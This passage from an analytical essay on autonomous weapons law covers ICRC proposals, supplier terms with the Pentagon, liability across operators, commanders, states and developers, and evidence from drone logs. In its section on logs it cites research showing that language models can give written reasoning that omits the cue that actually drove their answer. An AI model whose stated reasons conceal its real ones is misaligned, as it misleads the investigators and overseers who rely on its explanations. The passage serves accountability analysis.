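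In a working paper, the ICRC (2026) also wants to restrict autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks. A farmer's truck that carries shells is military only by its use, so a drone could no longer select it without a person. This would remove the decisions that current models are least able to make, but some lawful targets would escape. A person could still choose the truck and send a drone after it.

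The ICRC argues that non-deterministic AI makes weapons much less predictable. A VLA with flow matching is literally non-deterministic, because it starts each movement from random noise. An engineer can make it reuse the same noise, so that a drone responds to the same image and order in the same way every time. But the drone may still do something unexpected when the camera moves or a second truck appears. A treaty would have to define predictability by how well tests forecast a weapon's behaviour in new situations, or manufacturers could comply just by reusing the same noise.

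Supporters make two further arguments. Austria fears that without common rules, each state will interpret the law differently, and the dispute over modified systems suggests that this is already happening. The ICRC adds that prevention has worked before, citing the 1995 CCW protocol that banned blinding lasers before armies used them widely. That precedent is encouraging, but autonomous drones would be harder to restrict because many generals want them, whereas few thought they needed blinding lasers.

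Russia told the September meeting that the law of war already applies in full, that states should decide for themselves how to exercise human control, and that these weapons can reduce harm to civilians. India warned against stigmatising new technology. Turkey, which, like the United States, is not a party to Additional Protocol I, insisted that the expert group's text creates no new obligations and doesn't require constant direct human control.

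The claim that existing law is sufficient is right about the principles, since bombing a farmer is already unlawful. It is much weaker on procedure. Engineers and commanders need to know how large a change to a model requires a new review and how long a drone may search on one order, and existing law doesn't specify either.

A better objection to the treaty is that compliance would be hard to verify. Inspectors can count missiles, but two drones may differ only in whether a line of software requires approval before an attack. It may also be impossible to tell from wreckage whether a drone needed that approval, as with Russia's V2U. A state that obeys the treaty might then face an enemy that cheats undetected.

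Supporters could also negotiate a treaty outside the CCW, as states did for anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. South Africa, South Korea and India warned in September against splitting the talks. A treaty without the United States, Russia, Israel and India would leave out many of the armies most likely to use these weapons. Members can also withdraw, as Finland, Poland and the Baltic states have from the mine treaty because of the threat from Russia. Even so, such a treaty could change what law-abiding armies buy and what their suppliers have to test and record, without anyone needing to inspect an enemy's drones.

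### Suppliers' terms as a rule

In early 2026, the strictest limit on one of the Pentagon's AI models came from its developer, Anthropic, whose terms barred the use of Claude for fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted to use the model for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused on 26 February. He accepted that autonomous weapons might prove necessary for national defence, but said current frontier models were not reliable enough to power them. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic challenged this in court.

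The Pentagon had a serious argument. Voters can remove a government but not a company's board, and an army can't plan operations if a supplier may object halfway through. But a manufacturer should be free not to sell its product for a task it knows the product is unsuitable for, and Amodei's judgement about reliability fits the test results for VLMs and VLAs. Buying from another supplier, which the Pentagon also did, was the stronger remedy.

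OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon at the end of February. The published terms bar its AI from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control, and they cite the January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09. OpenAI said the contract holds the Pentagon to these policies as they stood at the time of the agreement. But the directive doesn't require a person to approve every attack, so the clause allows much that Anthropic's terms prohibited.

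Suppliers of open-weight models have less influence. They can attach conditions to a download, and some of these also apply to models built on the original. OpenVLA, for example, builds on Meta's Llama 2, so anyone who adapts OpenVLA also has to follow the Llama licence, whose use policy prohibits military applications. Meta made an exception for American national security agencies and their contractors in November 2024. But a licence works only if the supplier can find the user and sue. Russian developers adapt Llama anyway, as Bondar reports, and Meta can't delete their copies. Other open-weight models come with licences that don't restrict military use.

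The supplier of a closed model can cut off access, at least while the model runs on the supplier's or a partner's servers. The supplier loses that power once the model is on board a drone, so contract terms work best before delivery.

### One strike, five possible defendants

Suppose a defence company builds the drone's VLA on another firm's open-weight model. The company later retrains the VLA, and the army fields the update without a new review. The week after the retraining, the drone sends its operator a picture of a blue truck beside a house, and the operator approves a strike after eight seconds. It is the wrong truck, carrying vegetables, and the strike kills the driver.

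The operator probably hasn't committed a war crime. The Rome Statute, which governs the International Criminal Court, covers attacks intentionally directed against civilians, and the operator honestly believed that the truck was military. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held in the Galić case that recklessness can be enough, so an operator who approved pictures without looking at them would be at greater risk of conviction. An army can punish even simple negligence, but the queue of other drones may have allowed the operator only eight seconds.

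The commander's responsibility depends on what the commander knew. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, commanders answer for crimes by subordinates that they knew or should have known about and failed to prevent or punish. That doctrine fits badly here because the operator committed no crime and a drone can't commit one. A prosecutor would do better to examine the commander's own decision to use an untested update near houses. If the commander had read a report that the new version confused similar trucks, launching the drone could be reckless. If nobody had passed the report on, whoever withheld it is at fault.

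In principle, the state is the easiest party to hold responsible. Additional Protocol I makes a party to a conflict responsible for everything its armed forces do, and liable to pay compensation for violations if the case demands it. The victim's family still has to show a violation, and a reasonable mistake made after feasible checks may not count as one. The skipped review helps them, because a state bound by Article 36 had to carry it out regardless of what anyone in the field believed. But the family would rarely find a court to hear the claim. Foreign courts generally can't try a state for its military operations, and another government normally has to bring an international claim.

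American law protects the developer almost as well. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court shielded military contractors from claims over design defects if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned the government of dangers it knew about. It is unclear how a VLA would meet a "reasonably precise" specification, since no document describes how it will respond to each scene. A developer that hid poor test results would lose this defence.

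The families of the passengers on Iran Air Flight 655 sued the United States and the companies that built the Aegis system. In 1992, a federal appeals court dismissed the claims in *Koohi v. United States*, partly because American law bars suits over combat activities in wartime. In 1996, eight years after the attack, the US government reached a settlement with Iran and agreed to pay the victims' families $61.8 million without accepting legal liability.

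European law is less settled. The EU's AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes. A new EU directive on product liability, which covers products sold from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and can make a manufacturer liable for a faulty open-source component in its product. The directive was written with consumers in mind, and no court has yet applied it to the death of a civilian in a foreign war.

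The supplier of the base model is the hardest to hold liable. It didn't train the model to fly or attack, may never have heard of the drone, and probably disclaimed liability in its licence. The EU directive also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A supplier that knowingly helped an army carry out unlawful attacks could be an accomplice, but publishing a general model falls far short of that.

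### Sparrow's gap and the commander's gamble

In this example, all five may escape punishment although the driver did nothing to deserve attack. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that such cases are a reason not to use autonomous weapons at all. He assumed that a just war requires someone to be justly responsible for each death. If a machine learns and makes its own choices, he argued, its programmers can't foresee them and its commander doesn't determine them, so blaming either would be unfair. Punishing the machine would be pointless because it can't suffer.

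A natural reply to Sparrow is that a commander who can't predict what a weapon will do should answer for using it anyway. A person who fires a gun into a wood is still to blame for hitting someone they didn't know was there. This reply is persuasive for VLAs, which are far from the independent agents Sparrow had in mind. Their errors are also partly foreseeable. If a drone picks the wrong target in 1% of attacks, an army that carries out 1,000 attacks should expect about ten on the wrong target. The officer who approves the campaign can know that some attacks will go wrong, even though nobody can say which. The right person to question may therefore be the senior officer who accepted the error rate, several ranks above the operator.

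The reply assumes that the officer knew the error rate. If the only tests were in the wrong terrain or on an older version, that rate was of little use. It is fair to blame an officer who launched without asking about the tests, but less so if the developer gave false assurances. Even if the moral case is convincing, the officer may not have committed a crime, because accepting a small known risk of error is a normal part of using artillery and bombs. Someone is therefore morally responsible more often than Sparrow's argument suggests, though criminal law still leaves a wider gap than it should.

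The expert group's December draft says that states and individuals remain responsible at all times, since "responsibility and accountability cannot be transferred to machines". Stop Killer Robots' *Box V* (2026) welcomes this wording. The wording rules out blaming the machine, but it doesn't specify which individual is responsible or how careless that person must have been to be held responsible.

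### The nearest person takes the blame

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, worries that when an automated system fails, the public will blame its operator, who may have had little real control. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) compares the operator to the part of a car that is designed to collapse in a crash, except that the operator takes the blame to the benefit of the system's makers, while a car's crumple zone protects the driver. Elish's cases include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France Flight 447.

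In 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman crossing a road in Arizona. The car's software had failed to classify her correctly, and Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking whenever its own software was driving. Prosecutors brought criminal charges against the safety driver, who had been looking away from the road, but not against Uber. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

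The driver was at fault, and an operator who approves a strike after eight seconds might be too. But when software records a name beside every approval, investigators can find the operator's error much more easily than a decision made months earlier to give one person ten drones. They should therefore also ask who set the workload, who accepted the test results and who skipped the review.

### Making the state pay without proving fault

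In *War Torts* (2016), law professor Rebecca Crootof argues that an autonomous weapon can commit a serious violation of the law of war without anyone having acted wilfully, which leaves no war criminal to convict. She proposes treating such a violation as a tort, a civil wrong for which a court can order compensation. The state that used the weapon would have to pay even if none of its people was at fault. Criminal law would still apply to people who acted wilfully or recklessly.

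States have already accepted liability without proof of negligence in a 1972 convention, which makes a state that launches a space object liable for any damage the object causes on the ground. After a Soviet satellite scattered radioactive debris over Canada in 1978, the Soviet Union paid C$3 million.

Liability would also give armies a financial reason to prevent errors. A safeguard pays for itself if

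C < Δp · L

where C is its cost per attack, Δp the reduction in the probability of a wrongful attack, and L the compensation. Suppose a second sensor costs $300 per drone and cuts wrongful attacks from 2% to 1%. If the state has to pay $500,000 for each, the sensor saves $5,000 per attack and is clearly worth buying. If the state pays $5,000, which is in the range of many American condolence payments in Iraq and Afghanistan, the saving is only $50, and an accountant would leave the sensor out.

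Crootof's rule would need the agreement of the states that would have to pay, and a country that won't accept a binding treaty on these weapons is unlikely to agree to pay automatically for their mistakes. An army that has to pay for a drone's errors but not for an artillery crew's may also use artillery instead and kill more people. The rule would work better if it covered wrongful harm from every weapon, though that would make it even harder to negotiate. A national compensation fund is a more realistic start because a parliament could create one on its own.

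### What logs and explanations can prove

Even liability without fault requires proof that a particular drone caused the harm. A useful log would record the exact order, the model version, each image, each movement the model produced, and every approval with its time. An investigator could use it to establish that the army had fielded an unreviewed update, that the operator saw the house for eight seconds, and that both trucks were in view when the drone turned.

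A log can't establish what the truck was carrying. It also doesn't show what the commander knew, unless the army keeps its test reports and records who read them.

The model's reason for choosing one truck is harder to prove. A strict VLA gives no reasons, and those written by other models may be misleading. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) showed that a language model's answers can depend on a hidden cue that its written reasoning never mentions. An investigator who reads "target matches the description" in a log shouldn't assume that this is why the model chose the truck.

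Replaying the flight gives better evidence. The investigator loads the same version of the model on the same type of computer, supplies the recorded order, images and random noise, and checks that the model produces the same movement. The investigator then changes one thing at a time, which can show what influenced the model. If it chooses the other truck after the two swap places in the image, position rather than colour probably determined the choice. However, edited images may look unnatural and cause errors of their own.

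An attack drone usually destroys its log along with the target. If it records one image per decision and makes 2.5 decisions a second, a ten-minute flight produces 1,500 images, or 300 MB at 200 kB each. Sending them all over a one-megabit-a-second link would take 40 minutes. Sending only the last one would take less than two seconds, so unless the enemy is jamming the link, the drone could transmit the image it used for its final choice. Records of the model version, the order and the approval can stay on the ground.

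The army that made the mistake normally holds all these records. Soon after the flight, it could give an outside body a digital fingerprint of each log, which would reveal later tampering without disclosing the contents, but the army could still withhold the log itself. Under the December draft, states should investigate and report incidents through internal mechanisms, so the driver's family would still depend on the army to investigate itself.
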